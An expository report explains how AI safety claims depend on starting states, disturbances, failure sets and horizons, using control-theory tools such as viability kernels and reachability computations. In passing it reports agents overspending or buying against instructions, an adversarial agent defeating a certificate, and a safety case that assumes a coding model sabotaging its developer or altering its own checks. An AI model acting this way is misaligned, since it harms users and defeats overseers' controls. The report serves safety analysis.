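# The starting conditions under which an AI system's safety claims hold

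## Safety claims and the conditions attached to them

A safety claim about an AI system states that, under specified conditions, the system will not cause a specified harm, or will do so with at most a stated probability. The conditions matter because a lane-keeping system may be safe on a dry motorway but unsafe on ice, and a coding assistant that is harmless in a test environment may do considerable damage once it can write to a company's servers. Control theorists, who study how to steer machines and processes, have a precise language for such conditions, while makers of automated vehicles and developers of large AI models state theirs mostly in prose.

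"This agent will not overspend the user's budget" is a safety claim about an AI agent, which is a language model connected to tools it can act through, such as a browser or a payment service. Agents do overspend, and *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one case. The claim is too incomplete to check. It leaves open what the shopping cart already holds when the agent takes over, whether the agent can remove items or only add them, whether prices can change, whether an attacker can plant instructions on a web page, and whether the promise covers one purchase or a year of them.

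Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, tested a version of the claim that fills most of these gaps. On a simulated shopping site, an agent had to bring a cart's total below $50 before checkout by removing at most five items. From eight starting carts, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in seven and Meta's smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in five. Those scores depend on the choice of carts as well as on the models. A cart of ten items at $12 each still costs $60 after five removals, so no agent can succeed with it. A cart with three items at $20, two at $10 and five at $5 costs $105. Removing the five most expensive items leaves $25 to pay, while removing the five cheapest leaves $80.

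### The parts of a claim

The *state* of a system consists of the variables that, together with future inputs, determine what the system and its surroundings do next. For the shopping agent, these are the items and their prices, the number of removals left, and whether the order has gone through. The number of removals left is included because two identical carts can turn out differently if the agent can still remove five items from one and none from the other. An *action* is something the system can do at one step, such as removing an item. A *disturbance* is any influence the system does not choose, including weather, users and attackers. The *dynamics* are the rule that determines the next state from the present state, the action and the disturbance. The *failure set* contains the states that count as harm, and the *time horizon* is the period the claim covers.

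Choosing the failure set takes some care. *Safety with Agency* (2025), which applies control theory to AI assistance for racing drivers, includes every state in which the car is off the track or touching another vehicle. For the shopping agent, the failure set should include only completed orders above $50. If it included every cart above $50, paid for or not, the agent with the $105 cart would have failed before it began.

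The available actions can also differ from the ones the user has in mind. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a hypothetical user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway, and the retailer accepts the order because an access token, which the user may have approved weeks earlier, still permits checkout. The instruction not to buy never leaves the company that runs the agent. The proposed remedy is to turn the request into limits that the other companies can enforce. The agent may search for 15 minutes, but it may not buy anything or pass purchasing power to another agent. In control terms, the time limit sets the horizon, and the other two limits restrict the set of actions.

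With x for the state, u for the action and d for the disturbance, the dynamics are xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, dₜ). A controller, meaning any rule for choosing actions, supplies each uₜ. Let S be a set of starting states, D the set of disturbances that the claim allows for, F the failure set and T the horizon. The general form of a conditional safety claim is then:

∀ x₀ ∈ S, ∀ d ∈ D, ∀ t ≤ T: xₜ ∉ F

In words, for every start in S and every disturbance in D, the system stays out of F up to time T. The formula has a meaning only once the controller is fixed, so *Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis* (2022) defines a safe set together with a control law. Applying that law from any start in the set keeps the system within its constraints at all later times, for all disturbances.

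In the shopping example, if prices stay fixed, S contains the carts that cost at most $50 without their five most expensive items. If each price can rise by up to 10% after the agent removes its last item, the remaining items must cost at most $45.45 at the old prices. A cart that costs $48 without those five items is therefore a safe start under fixed prices but an unsafe one under rising prices, even though the cart and the agent are the same.

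S is also smaller than the set of states where no harm has yet occurred. The ten $12 items do no harm while they sit in the cart, but if checkout must follow, the order is already certain to exceed the budget. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that a machine's state can satisfy every constraint now and still be unsafe, because the machine will inevitably violate one later. Control theorists use the term "viability kernel" for the largest safe set that any choice of actions can achieve.

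### What "some", "every" and "ever" change

Pandya and colleagues define the safe set as the states from which some policy, or controller, avoids failure for all time. A designer can use this set to see what is possible. The $105 cart is in the set, but an agent that removes cheap items first will still overspend when it starts from that cart. A claim about one agent is more useful to the person whose money is at stake, but it no longer applies once the developer replaces the model.

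Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, sought a safety claim that holds for every controller. They placed a filter between a language model and its tools to block certain tool calls in certain states, and they bounded the probability of harm for any model whose executed calls the filter permits. They compared this with a narrower claim in a simulated file system, where harm included altering production files before anyone had confirmed the change. They logged 4,000 runs of a competent agent that avoided the dangerous sequences of calls. A certificate for that agent alone put the risk at zero and blocked nothing. It did not cover other controllers, and an adversarial one with the same permissions caused harm with probability 1. The filter built for every controller blocked 4.2% of the combinations of state and action, and with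 it in place the adversary caused no harm.

Safety in control theory has traditionally meant safety against every disturbance. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a tutorial on one way of computing safe sets, treats two aircraft as players in a game. One pilot steers to keep the required five miles of separation, and the other, in the role of the disturbance, steers to break it. A starting state is safe if the first pilot can maintain that separation whatever the second does. *HJRNO* (2025) defines the unsafe starting states as those from which, for every control, some disturbance forces the system into failure within the time horizon.

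The order of "every" and "some" matters in a safety claim because it determines whether the agent sees a disturbance before choosing its action. Suppose an agent must buy one of two train tickets, each priced exactly at its budget, and one of the two sellers will add a fee. If the agent sees the fee before it commits, it can buy from the other seller, so the start is safe. The start is unsafe if the agent must commit first, because whichever seller it chooses could be the one that adds the fee. Bansal and colleagues use the cautious convention, in which the disturbance can respond to each control input. They note that a gust of wind does not really respond to a pilot, but one of the possible gusts will be the worst for whatever the pilot has chosen.

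When D is wide, this demand can leave S empty. An agent that reads the open web may encounter almost any text, and perhaps no useful agent is safe against all of it. Claims about AI systems often give only a probability of safety instead, and this may involve two separate probabilities. In a test on a small grid whose true behaviour they knew, Baheri and Wei required a risk of at most 0.10 within 16 steps, with 95% confidence. The 0.10 is the limit on risk in a single run, while the 95% confidence is needed because they estimated the environment's behaviour from logged data, and an unlucky sample could make the bound wrong. For one filter, they calculated a bound of 0.072, which overestimated the true risk of 0.009 under the worst permitted controller.

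A probabilistic claim depends on assumptions about where the probabilities come from. Baheri and Wei's bound still holds after a change of model only if the environment, the interface, the permissions, the variables that represent the state and the notion of harm all stay the same. It also fails if a tool call can return a result that the engineers didn't list as possible, and an attacker has a strong incentive to look for such a result.

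The strength of a safety claim also depends on the period it covers. A claim for all time is much stronger than a claim for one task, because small risks add up. An agent with a 0.1% chance of overspending on each task, independently of the others, has about a 63% chance of doing so at least once in a thousand tasks. A claim about the end of a period also differs from a claim about every point within it. An account that is overdrawn on the 10th of the month and back in credit on the 30th satisfies a claim about month-end balances but violates a claim that the account never goes below zero. For irreversible harms, the claim normally needs to cover every point in the period.

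### Safety cases

Outside control theory, safety claims are usually made through a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given context of use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), safety cases were formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a definition from a Ministry of Defence standard, which requires the system to be safe "for a given application in a given environment".

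A safety case has a claim, an argument, evidence and a context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) calls the claim the objective and the context the scope, and sketches all four for an imaginary general-purpose model. The claim is that the yearly probability of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million. The argument is that the model lacks the capabilities such an event would require, and the evidence includes capability tests and reports from outside experts who tried to make it misbehave. The context describes the model, its training, its safeguards and its availability to anyone with a free online account. The context also includes an expiry condition. The argument allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and supporting software, and for a stated amount of further training. Beyond those allowances,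 the developer must prepare a new case.

The context corresponds to S and D. The description of the model, its safeguards and its access rights specifies where the system starts and what it can do. The assumptions about users and attackers specify which disturbances the claim allows for. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed example for a fictional firm, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write the robots' software. The claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. The table sets that claim beside the shopping claim with fixed prices.

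| Part of the claim | Shopping agent | RobotCorp's coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting conditions | Carts that cost at most $50 without their five dearest items | A named model version, supporting software and set of permissions |
| Actions | Removing up to five items | Writing and submitting software changes |
| Disturbances | None | Sabotage by the model itself, up to a stated level of skill and access |
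| Failure | A completed order above $50 | A loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty |
| Horizon | Until checkout | Three months |

The model is supposed to be RobotCorp's controller, but its behaviour belongs in the set of disturbances, D, because the reviewers do not choose it. Barrett and colleagues assume that the model may be working against the firm, and they ask whether code review and physical limits on the robots would prevent harm anyway. They assume that the model writes code at least as well as the firm's best reviewer and can spread an attack over many separate changes. They also assume that it cannot alter the environment in which the checks run, so the claim does not cover a model that could.

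The table simplifies the claim's time horizon. The claim covers three months of the agent's work, but Barrett and colleagues count harm over the whole life of the robots that contain its code. If the agent introduces a flaw in the second month and it injures people years later, those injuries count against the claim. The case is also more a plan than a proof, because much of its evidence does not exist yet. It is meant to support a decision on funding further work.

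Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases for advanced AI usually begin too late. In older industries, a safety case follows a system from early development to decommissioning, whereas AI safety cases focus on the decision to deploy. In this report's terms, they treat the starting state as given and include little about the design and training choices that produced it.

### Where the set comes from

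An engineer can specify S by computing it from the dynamics, the available actions, the disturbances and the failure set, working backwards from failure to the starting states that avoid it. The result can exclude states that looked harmless, as with the ten $12 items. It is only as accurate as the model of the dynamics, and Bansal and colleagues warn that computing it on a grid takes exponentially more work as the number of state variables grows.

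Makers of automated vehicles usually declare the set instead. Their operational design domain sets out the circumstances, including assumptions about behaviour, in which they expect the system to be safe (*Human-AI Safety*, 2024). A manufacturer might declare motorways, daylight and speeds below a certain limit, then gather evidence that the vehicle operates safely in those conditions. *Safety with Agency* likens the domain to a social contract between the operator, the public and policymakers, and lists the available controls and the failure set among its core components. Both are also inputs to the computation.

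AI developers write their conditions into safety cases and related documents, as in the RobotCorp example. Here too, the developer picks the conditions first and argues for safety afterwards. This procedure doesn't guarantee that every start within the conditions is safe, or show how far the conditions are from the nearest unsafe start. A computed set would do both if someone could supply the state variables and the dynamics. The computation takes a few lines of arithmetic for a shopping cart, but nobody has a complete list of the variables for a language model with access to the open web. It is still unclear how far computed sets can inform declared and written ones for modern AI systems.

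## Viability kernels and backward reachable sets

To compute safe starting states, control theorists begin with a constraint set K, which contains every state outside the failure set. The *viability kernel* of K is the set of starting states from which at least one choice of actions keeps the system in K. The name comes from viability theory, a branch of mathematics that Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre date to 1976 in *Viability Theory* (2011). Their examples range from landing aircraft to managing renewable resources and financial portfolios. They describe the method as an inverse approach, since it takes a property, such as staying in K, and finds all the starting states that allow it, whereas a simulation works forward from one starting state.

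### A car braking before a wall

School physics is enough to find the viability kernel of a car heading straight for a wall. The state is the car's distance d from the wall and its speed v. The driver controls only the brake, which can slow the car at any rate from zero to a maximum, a. K contains every state with d ≥ 0, so a car that comes to rest touching the wall counts as safe.

Under full braking the speed falls steadily from v to zero, which takes v/a seconds. The average speed over that time is v/2, so the car travels v²/(2a) before it stops. It stops in time if that distance is no greater than d, or equivalently if:

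v² ≤ 2ad

Braking less hard at any moment makes the car travel further, so if full braking fails, every other use of the brake fails too. The inequality therefore describes the whole viability kernel.

If a is 8 m/s² on a dry road, the highest safe speed at 50 m from the wall is √800, or 28.3 m/s (102 km/h). If a is 4 m/s² on a wet road, it is √400, or 20 m/s (72 km/h). A car 50 m away and travelling at 25 m/s needs 39 m to stop on the dry road and 78 m on the wet one. On the wet road it reaches the wall after 2.5 seconds of full braking, still moving at 15 m/s. The distance and speed are the same in both cases, so a safety claim that mentions only those two variables cannot be right for both roads.

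*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) uses the same example and plots the boundary as a parabola. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* derives the same curve for a spacecraft approaching an obstacle, with thrust in place of brakes.

The kernel depends on which actions the model includes. A driver who could also steer might escape from some states that the inequality rules out. The formula also assumes that the brakes act immediately, and any delay shrinks the safe set.

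A similar calculation helps in testing AI drivers, because a crash that was already unavoidable at the start of a test is weak evidence about the driver. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) measures how AI driving models react to hazards inserted into their path. It classes a collision as unavoidable if no constant deceleration up to 8 m/s² along the car's original path would prevent it within four seconds, so the label does not depend on the model under test. Unavoidable collisions occurred only at a look-ahead time of half a second, where they made up 22% of the samples in one dataset and 28% in the other. Excluding them changed the benchmark's main measure by at most 0.2 percentage points. Since the criterion ignores swerving, some of these collisions may have been avoidable.

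### Some control or every control

Mitchell (2015), in *A Summary of Recent Progress on Efficient Parametric Approximations*, defines the viability kernel alongside two related sets. With u for the whole course of the control, w for that of the disturbance (since d is now a distance), and t for any time within the horizon, they are:

Viability kernel: {x₀ : ∃u ∀t, xₜ ∈ K}

Invariance kernel: {x₀ : ∀u ∀t, xₜ ∈ K}

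Discriminating kernel: {x₀ : ∃u ∀w ∀t, xₜ ∈ K}

The *invariance kernel* is the set of starting states from which every control keeps the system in K. One possible control for the car is never braking, so over an unlimited horizon only a stationary car is in the kernel. Over a short horizon the kernel is larger. A car 50 m from the wall and moving at 25 m/s takes two seconds to reach it without braking, so this starting state is in the kernel for any horizon up to two seconds.

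Invariance kernels are useful when nobody can guarantee how the controller will behave. Baheri and Wei's filter for AI agents serves the same purpose, and *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (2021) sets out the general principle. A policy that starts in the viability kernel is safe if it uses only state-action pairs that lead back into the kernel, however badly it behaves otherwise. Blocking all other actions makes the whole viability kernel an invariance kernel.

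The *discriminating kernel* contains the starting states from which some control keeps the system in K against every disturbance. Suppose the road has wet and dry patches, so that the maximum braking varies unpredictably between 4 and 8 m/s². In the worst case the road is wet all the way, so the discriminating kernel is v² ≤ 8d. A car with d = 50 m and v = 25 m/s lies outside it, even though the car would stop in time if the road were dry.

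Better information about the disturbance can enlarge this set. In an example from *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (2026), a vehicle's braking strength is constant but known only to lie within a range. In each trial, the vehicle starts at the same distance from a wall, and its controller picks a speed, brakes fully and records a noisy measurement of the deceleration. The controller bases its next speed on a cautious estimate from the measurements so far. With the numbers above, it would start at 20 m/s from 50 m, and on a dry road it could increase its speed towards 28.3 m/s. Each trial ends with the vehicle at rest and back at the start, so learning does not reduce the safety margin. However, the guarantee becomes probabilistic, because a run of misleading measurements could make the estimate too high.

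### Reachable sets and tubes

Reachability analysis finds the same boundary by starting from a target set of failure states and working backwards to the states that lead there. Bansal and colleagues distinguish two results of this calculation. The *backward reachable set* contains the starting states from which the system is in the target set exactly at the end of the time horizon. The *backward reachable tube* contains those from which it enters the target set at any time up to then.

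Both also depend on what the control is doing. Mitchell, in *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis*, calls a tube maximal if some control reaches the target from each of its states, and minimal if every control does. When the target is the failure set F, the minimal tube contains the states from which failure is unavoidable:

Minimal tube of F: {x₀ : ∀u ∃t, xₜ ∈ F}

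This tube is the complement of the viability kernel. A start is outside the kernel if no control keeps the state in K at all times. Each control then lets the state leave K, and so enter F, at some time. The other two kernels have complements of the same form, with "some" and "every" exchanged. The table applies them to the car, with an unlimited horizon.

| Kernel | A start is inside if | A start is outside if | Highest safe speed at 50 m |
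|---|---|---|---|
| Viability, dry road | Some way of braking avoids the wall | Every way of braking hits the wall | 28.3 m/s |
| Invariance, dry road | Every way of braking avoids the wall | Some way of braking hits the wall | 0 m/s |
| Discriminating, road of unknown wetness | Some way of braking avoids the wall on every such road | The road can defeat every way of braking | 20 m/s |

For the viability and invariance kernels, the complement follows from logic alone. Characterizing the complement of the discriminating kernel requires a theorem, because the control and the disturbance may respond to each other. *A Differential Game with One Target and Two Players* (Cardaliaguet, 1994) describes a game between Ursula, who steers the state towards a target, and Victor, who tries to keep it away. Victor wins from exactly the starts in the discriminating kernel, a notion also found in Aubin's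 work, and Ursula wins from all the others in K.

The theorem assumes, among other things, that neither player gains by seeing the other's current move first. The car example meets this condition because full braking is best on any surface and a wet surface is worst however hard the car brakes. The choice between two train tickets, one with a hidden fee, does not meet it because the buyer would gain by knowing which ticket has the fee.

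Safety analysis needs the tube because the reachable sets for single instants can leave out a starting state from which failure is certain. Suppose a cycle path one metre wide crosses a wet road, 50 m ahead of a car travelling at 25 m/s. A driver who never brakes is on the path between 2.00 and 2.04 seconds from now. A driver who brakes fully reaches it at 2.50 seconds. The two are never on the path at the same instant, so the start belongs to none of the minimal reachable sets for single instants. Every driver still ends up on the path, so the minimal tube includes the start. Mitchell proves that a safe control exists exactly when the start lies outside this tube.

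Mitchell also gives an example of a tube that is easy to draw. An object drifts right at one unit per second and can move up or down at up to the same speed. An obstacle four units high is in its way. The states from which the object cannot avoid a collision form a triangle two units deep in front of the obstacle, because an object heading for the middle has to move two units up or down to get clear. Extending the horizon beyond two seconds adds nothing to the tube. If the obstacle is eight units high, the triangle is four units deep, so an object three units in front of the middle can avoid the smaller obstacle but not the larger.

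If the horizon is too short, the viability kernel includes starting states from which failure is inevitable. On the wet road, the car that starts 50 m from the wall at 25 m/s can avoid hitting it for at most 2.5 seconds, so it belongs to the kernel for a two-second horizon. A claim that it will not crash within two seconds is true but of little use to the driver, because the crash is already unavoidable.

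Kaynama, Maidens and colleagues (2012), in *Computing the Viability Kernel Using Maximal Reachable Sets*, warn against overestimating the kernel, because the extra states would be starts from which a violation is inevitable. For the same reason, an estimate of the tube should be too large rather than too small.

The terms vary between papers, so a reader has to check whether each paper's definition covers one instant or the whole period. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) calls the complement of the viability kernel a backward reachable tube, while *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) calls it a backward reachable set.

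The target can also be a goal G, in which case the tube contains the states the designer wants. The control is chosen to bring the system into G and the disturbance to keep it out, so the tube becomes {x₀ : ∃u ∀w ∃t, xₜ ∈ G}. Bansal and colleagues point out that the two inputs swap roles in the calculation. Success is not assured from states outside this tube, but those states are not necessarily dangerous.

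Avoiding failure and reaching a goal are separate properties. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019) illustrates this with a walking robot that can stay upright indefinitely but cannot get to its destination because obstacles block the way. The robot's state is in the viability kernel but outside the goal's backward reachable set. Similarly, a shopping agent can avoid overspending by never checking out, but then it cannot buy anything. A designer who wants both properties can compute a reach-avoid set, which contains the starting states from which the system can reach the goal without breaking its constraints on the way.

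### The best policy and the policy in use

Suppose the car on the dry road has an automatic controller that brakes at only half strength, 4 m/s². Its safe set is v² ≤ 8d, the same as for full braking on the wet road, so its highest safe speed at 50 m is 20 m/s. If the car starts 50 m from the wall at 25 m/s, full braking would stop it in time, but this controller will not. Switching to full braking would still prevent a crash during the first 0.95 seconds, in which the car covers 22 m. After that, no control can prevent one, and if the controller keeps braking at half strength, the car hits the wall at 15 m/s.

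Fixing the controller removes the distinction between "some control" and "every control". Aubin and colleagues note that each starting state in a deterministic system has only one future, so the states from which at least one future has a given property are the same as those from which every future has it. A deterministic policy without disturbances therefore has a single safe set. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) characterises this set, for robots that follow a fixed rule of motion, as the largest set of collision-free states that the robot never leaves under that rule. Some states outside the set are also collision-free, but the rule eventually leads the robot from them into an obstacle.

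A policy's safe set always lies inside the viability kernel, because if the policy keeps the system safe from a given start, then some control can. Retraining cannot make a start outside the kernel safe; that requires better brakes, more room or a different task. A better policy could handle a start that is inside the kernel but outside the current policy's safe set. For the half-strength controller at 50 m, these are the starts at speeds between 20 and 28.3 m/s.

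The same gap appears between language models in the shopping-cart task of Pandya and colleagues. GPT-4o's higher score means that it brought at least two carts under budget that Llama did not. Those carts are in the viability kernel because a safe sequence of removals existed, even though Llama did not find one. A safety claim about a particular AI policy therefore needs the safe set for that policy, since membership in the viability kernel establishes only that some policy could stay safe.

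*Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) distinguishes two sets of states for a system controlled by a neural network. The one-step "backreachable set" contains the states from which some permitted control leads to the target in the next step. The "backprojection set" contains the states from which the given network's control leads there. If the target is failure, a state outside the backreachable set cannot fail in the next step under any network. That result still holds if the network is replaced, as long as the limits on the controls stay the same, but a result about the backprojection set does not carry over to a new network.

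A fixed policy can lead to different futures from the same starting state, for instance if a language model generates its words partly at random or if prices change. The safe set depends on whether all of these futures must avoid failure or only some. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) separates the states from which a system controlled by a neural network *may* reach a target from those from which it *must*. A claim that a policy will not fail has to exclude every state from which it may fail. Excluding only the states from which it must fail could leave in a state from which an agent overspends on half its runs.

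### Nagumo's condition

The definitions so far refer to the whole future, but one can check a set by looking only at its edge. The mathematician Mitio Nagumo proved the underlying theorem in 1942. *The Method of Characteristics Revisited* (Aubin, 1999) explains that a system without controls can stay in a closed set if, at every state in the set, its velocity is "tangent" to the set in a broad sense that includes pointing inward. Every direction meets this condition at an interior state, so only the edge needs checking. When the system has controls, the condition is that at each point of the edge some available motion does not point outward. *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* (2018), a study of automated driving, uses a tangency condition of this kind to define controlled invariant sets, which are sets in which a suitable controller can always keep the system.

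At the edge of the car's viability kernel, its speed equals the limit √(2ad). As the car approaches the wall, d shrinks and so does the limit. Differentiating √(2ad) with respect to time, with d falling at rate v, shows that the limit at the edge falls at rate a, which is 8 m/s every second on the dry road. The car stays within the limit only if it slows at least that fast. Full braking slows it at exactly this rate, so the state moves along the edge until the car stops at the wall. Any weaker braking takes the state out of the kernel. Well inside the kernel, the driver can brake gently or not at all for a while.

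K itself fails the test, because a car touching the wall at 10 m/s is on the edge of K and its motion points through the wall however hard it brakes. The viability kernel is the largest part of K that passes, but smaller parts can pass too. For example, the wet-road set v² ≤ 8d passes on a dry road, where the car can brake harder than it needs to. A developer can therefore make a sound claim without knowing the kernel exactly.

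A car can be unable to keep obeying a rule even if every state the rule allows is safe. Suppose the car must stay at least two seconds' travel from the wall, so that v ≤ d/2. On the dry road, a car that obeys this rule at any speed up to 32 m/s can stop before the wall. But a car exactly at the two-second limit must slow down at a rate of v/2 to keep obeying the rule. At 25 m/s, that rate is 12.5 m/s², which is more than the brakes can deliver. The driver can still avoid the wall but is certain to break the rule first. Adding a speed limit of 16 m/s fixes this, because the required braking then never exceeds 8 m/s².

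Disturbances make it harder for the state to move away from the edge of the discriminating kernel. Cardaliaguet shows that if the state starts on this edge but not on the edge of K, Ursula can keep it as close to the kernel's edge as she likes for some time, even against a winning strategy of Victor's. On the road of unknown wetness, for example, full braking on a wet surface keeps the car in the safe set, but the car gains no margin until it reaches a drier patch.

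## Computing the safe set with grids and value functions

The car's safe set is a short formula because full braking is clearly the best action in every state. Most systems have no such obvious best action, so control theorists compute the safe set numerically. They start from the failure set and work backwards one time step at a time, removing the states from which failure is unavoidable, until a step removes no more states.

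### A recursion for the margin of safety

The calculation needs a function l(x) that measures how far the state x is from failure. The usual choice is the signed distance to the boundary of the failure set, positive outside the set and negative inside it. For the car heading towards the wall, l is the distance d.

This function describes only the present, while the *value function* V(x) looks ahead. It is the smallest margin the system will have from now on, if the controller acts so as to make that smallest margin as large as possible. *CrossSafe* (2026), a paper on safety filters for robots, gives the equation that V satisfies when there are no disturbances:

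V(x) = min( l(x), maxᵤ V(f(x, u)) )

The worst margin from now on, V, is the smaller of the current margin, l, and the worst margin from the next state onwards. The controller can affect only the margins from the next state onwards, by choosing the action u that leads to the next state with the highest V. If failure means l ≤ 0, a starting state is safe when V is positive.

Bansal and colleagues describe this step as turning a win-or-lose game into a game with a score. The score also gives the margin of the win or loss. In the shopping example with fixed prices, V is how much of the $50 budget is left after the best five removals. It is $25 for the $105 cart and −$10 for the cart of ten $12 items.

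V appears on both sides of the equation, so a program solves for V iteratively. The program starts with V equal to l, computes a new V from the right-hand side, and repeats until V stops changing. After n passes, V accounts for the next n steps.

### A grid worked by hand

Suppose the car's distance d and speed v are whole numbers. In each time step the driver either brakes, which lowers the speed by one, or coasts. The car then moves forward by its new speed. It crashes if d ≤ 0, so touching the wall now counts as a crash.

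Before the first pass, every state with d ≥ 1 counts as safe. The first pass removes the states from which both actions lead straight to a crash. One is (2, 3), where the car is at distance 2 and speed 3. Even if it brakes, it moves forward by 2 and hits the wall. The first pass also removes (1, 2), from which braking leads to (0, 1). It keeps (3, 3), because braking takes the car to (1, 2), where it has not yet crashed. The second pass removes (3, 3), because neither action leads to a state still in the set. The value of (3, 3) starts at 3, falls to 1 on the first pass and reaches 0 on the second.

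The table gives the smallest distance that still counts as safe after each pass.

| Pass | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 | Speed 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Third | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Fourth | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

The third pass removes (6, 4), because braking from there leads to (3, 3). The fourth changes nothing, so the calculation is finished for these speeds. A car at speed 3 needs a distance of at least 4, and a car at speed 4 needs at least 7. In general, a car at speed v needs at least 1 + v(v − 1)/2.

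If the computation removes a state on pass n, the best driver starting from that state can delay the crash for n steps. *A Novel Unified Framework for Solving Reachability, Viability and Invariance Problems* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2021) builds on this idea with a value function that records the longest time any control can postpone failure. This one function gives the unsafe tube for every horizon up to a chosen maximum, whereas the usual method has to store a separate solution for each. The method also doesn't need a signed distance, which is hard to construct when the failure set has an irregular shape.

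### The equation in continuous time

Real cars move continuously, and the road may vary. With w for the disturbance, as before, the recursion becomes V(x) = min( l(x), maxᵤ min_w V(f(x, u, w)) ). Subtracting V(x) from both sides and letting the time step shrink to zero gives the Hamilton-Jacobi variational inequality:

min{ l(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + maxᵤ min_w ∇V · f(x, u, w) } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x)

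Here f is the velocity of the state instead of the next state. The condition on the right sets the value at the end of the horizon, T, equal to the present margin, because no future remains. A solver starts there and works backwards in time.

The gradient ∇V gives how fast V changes with each state variable, so ∇V · f is the rate at which the state's motion changes V. The controller picks the action that maximizes this rate under the worst-case disturbance, which is the one that minimizes the rate for that action. The term ∂V/∂t is the rate at which V changes over time at a fixed state. It is never negative, because less remaining time means fewer chances to fail.

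The first entry, l(x) − V(x, t), stops the value from exceeding the present margin. The smaller of the two entries must be zero. If V equals l, the margin is at its lowest now. If V is below l, the margin will be lowest later, and V stays constant along the path that the best control and the worst disturbance produce. *MADR* (2025) explains that the purpose of this construction is to mark a state that enters the failure set as unsafe at all earlier times too. Without the first entry, the equation would give the backward reachable set instead of the tube.

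We can check the equation using the braking car. Over a long horizon, its value on a dry road is V = d − v²/(2a), the distance left after full braking. The derivative of V is 1 with respect to d and −v/a with respect to v. If the driver brakes at rate b, the distance changes at rate −v and the speed at rate −b, so ∇V · f = −v + vb/a. This is zero under full braking, b = a, as the equation requires.

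The same V also gives safe sets with a margin. From any state with V ≥ 5, the car can stop at least five metres short of the wall, and a car that starts in this set of states can stay in it. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) states this property for value functions in general, so a designer who wants more caution can raise the threshold without recomputing V.

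### Saint-Pierre's viability algorithm

Viability theorists have a way to compute the kernel without a value function. Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre (1993), in *An Algorithm for Viability Kernels in Hoelderian Case*, approximated the kernel of a continuous system by the kernels of discrete systems, and the constraint set by finite sets of points. They proved that the approximations converge. Saint-Pierre published the resulting algorithm in 1994. With F(x) for the set of next states that the available actions can reach from x, it is:

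K⁰ = K, Kⁿ⁺¹ = { x ∈ Kⁿ : F(x) contains a state in Kⁿ }

On the hand-worked grid, this removes the same states on the same passes as the value recursion. It stores only a yes or no for each point, so it uses less memory, but it gives no margin.

On a finer grid for a real machine, an action rarely takes the system exactly to another grid point, so the algorithm enlarges each landing point to a small region that is sure to contain at least one grid point. Liniger and Lygeros (2017), in *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory*, used the method to keep miniature race cars on a track. They point out that this enlargement gives an outer approximation of the kernel, so the result can include states from which the car will leave the track.

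### Keeping errors on the safe side

A single unsafe starting state makes a safety claim false, so the computed set must be an inner approximation, that is, a subset of the true safe set. Its complement is then an outer approximation of the unsafe tube.

The hand-worked grid marks the state (4, 3) as safe, but a car that brakes smoothly would crash from it. If the smooth car slows by one unit of speed per time step, it travels v²/2 before it stops, which is 4.5 from speed 3. The grid car travels only 2 + 1 = 3 because it brakes before it moves in each step. If it moved before braking, it would travel 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, and the computed safe set would be conservative.

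Rounding causes a separate error. Suppose a car that follows the grid's own rules is at distance 4 with a speed of 3.4. The nearest grid point is (4, 3), which is safe. But even with full braking, the car moves forward by 2.4, 1.4 and 0.4, a total of 4.2, and hits the wall.

Finer grids reduce such errors but don't determine whether the computed value is too high or too low. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* states that standard Hamilton-Jacobi solvers and viability algorithms can't guarantee the direction of the error at any finite resolution. It proposes a method that computes bounds over whole cells instead of values at single points. For each cell, the program finds the lowest and highest values l could take and lists every cell the system could reach next. Running the recursion with the worst of these possibilities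 gives a lower bound on V, and running it with the best gives an upper bound. If the lower bound is positive, the whole cell is safe. If the upper bound is zero or less, and the system has finitely many actions, all of which the program has checked, the whole cell is unsafe. The program splits the remaining cells and repeats the computation.

One test used a simulated vehicle that moves at constant speed and must steer to avoid a round obstacle. On a grid of 1.73 million cells, before any cells were split, the method certified 973,616 as safe and 464,032 as unsafe. The other 17% remained undecided, and a safety claim has to treat them as unsafe. Simulations from a random state in each certified safe cell kept at least the guaranteed margin for 1,000 steps.

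Liniger and Lygeros treat grid error as a disturbance. If one step multiplies the distance between two nearby states by at most L, and a cell has radius r, the true next state lies within Lr of the one computed from the cell's centre. They compute the discriminating kernel against a disturbance of that size, so every state in an accepted cell has a safe action. On their finer grid this took 110 hours, compared with 12 hours for the ordinary viability kernel.

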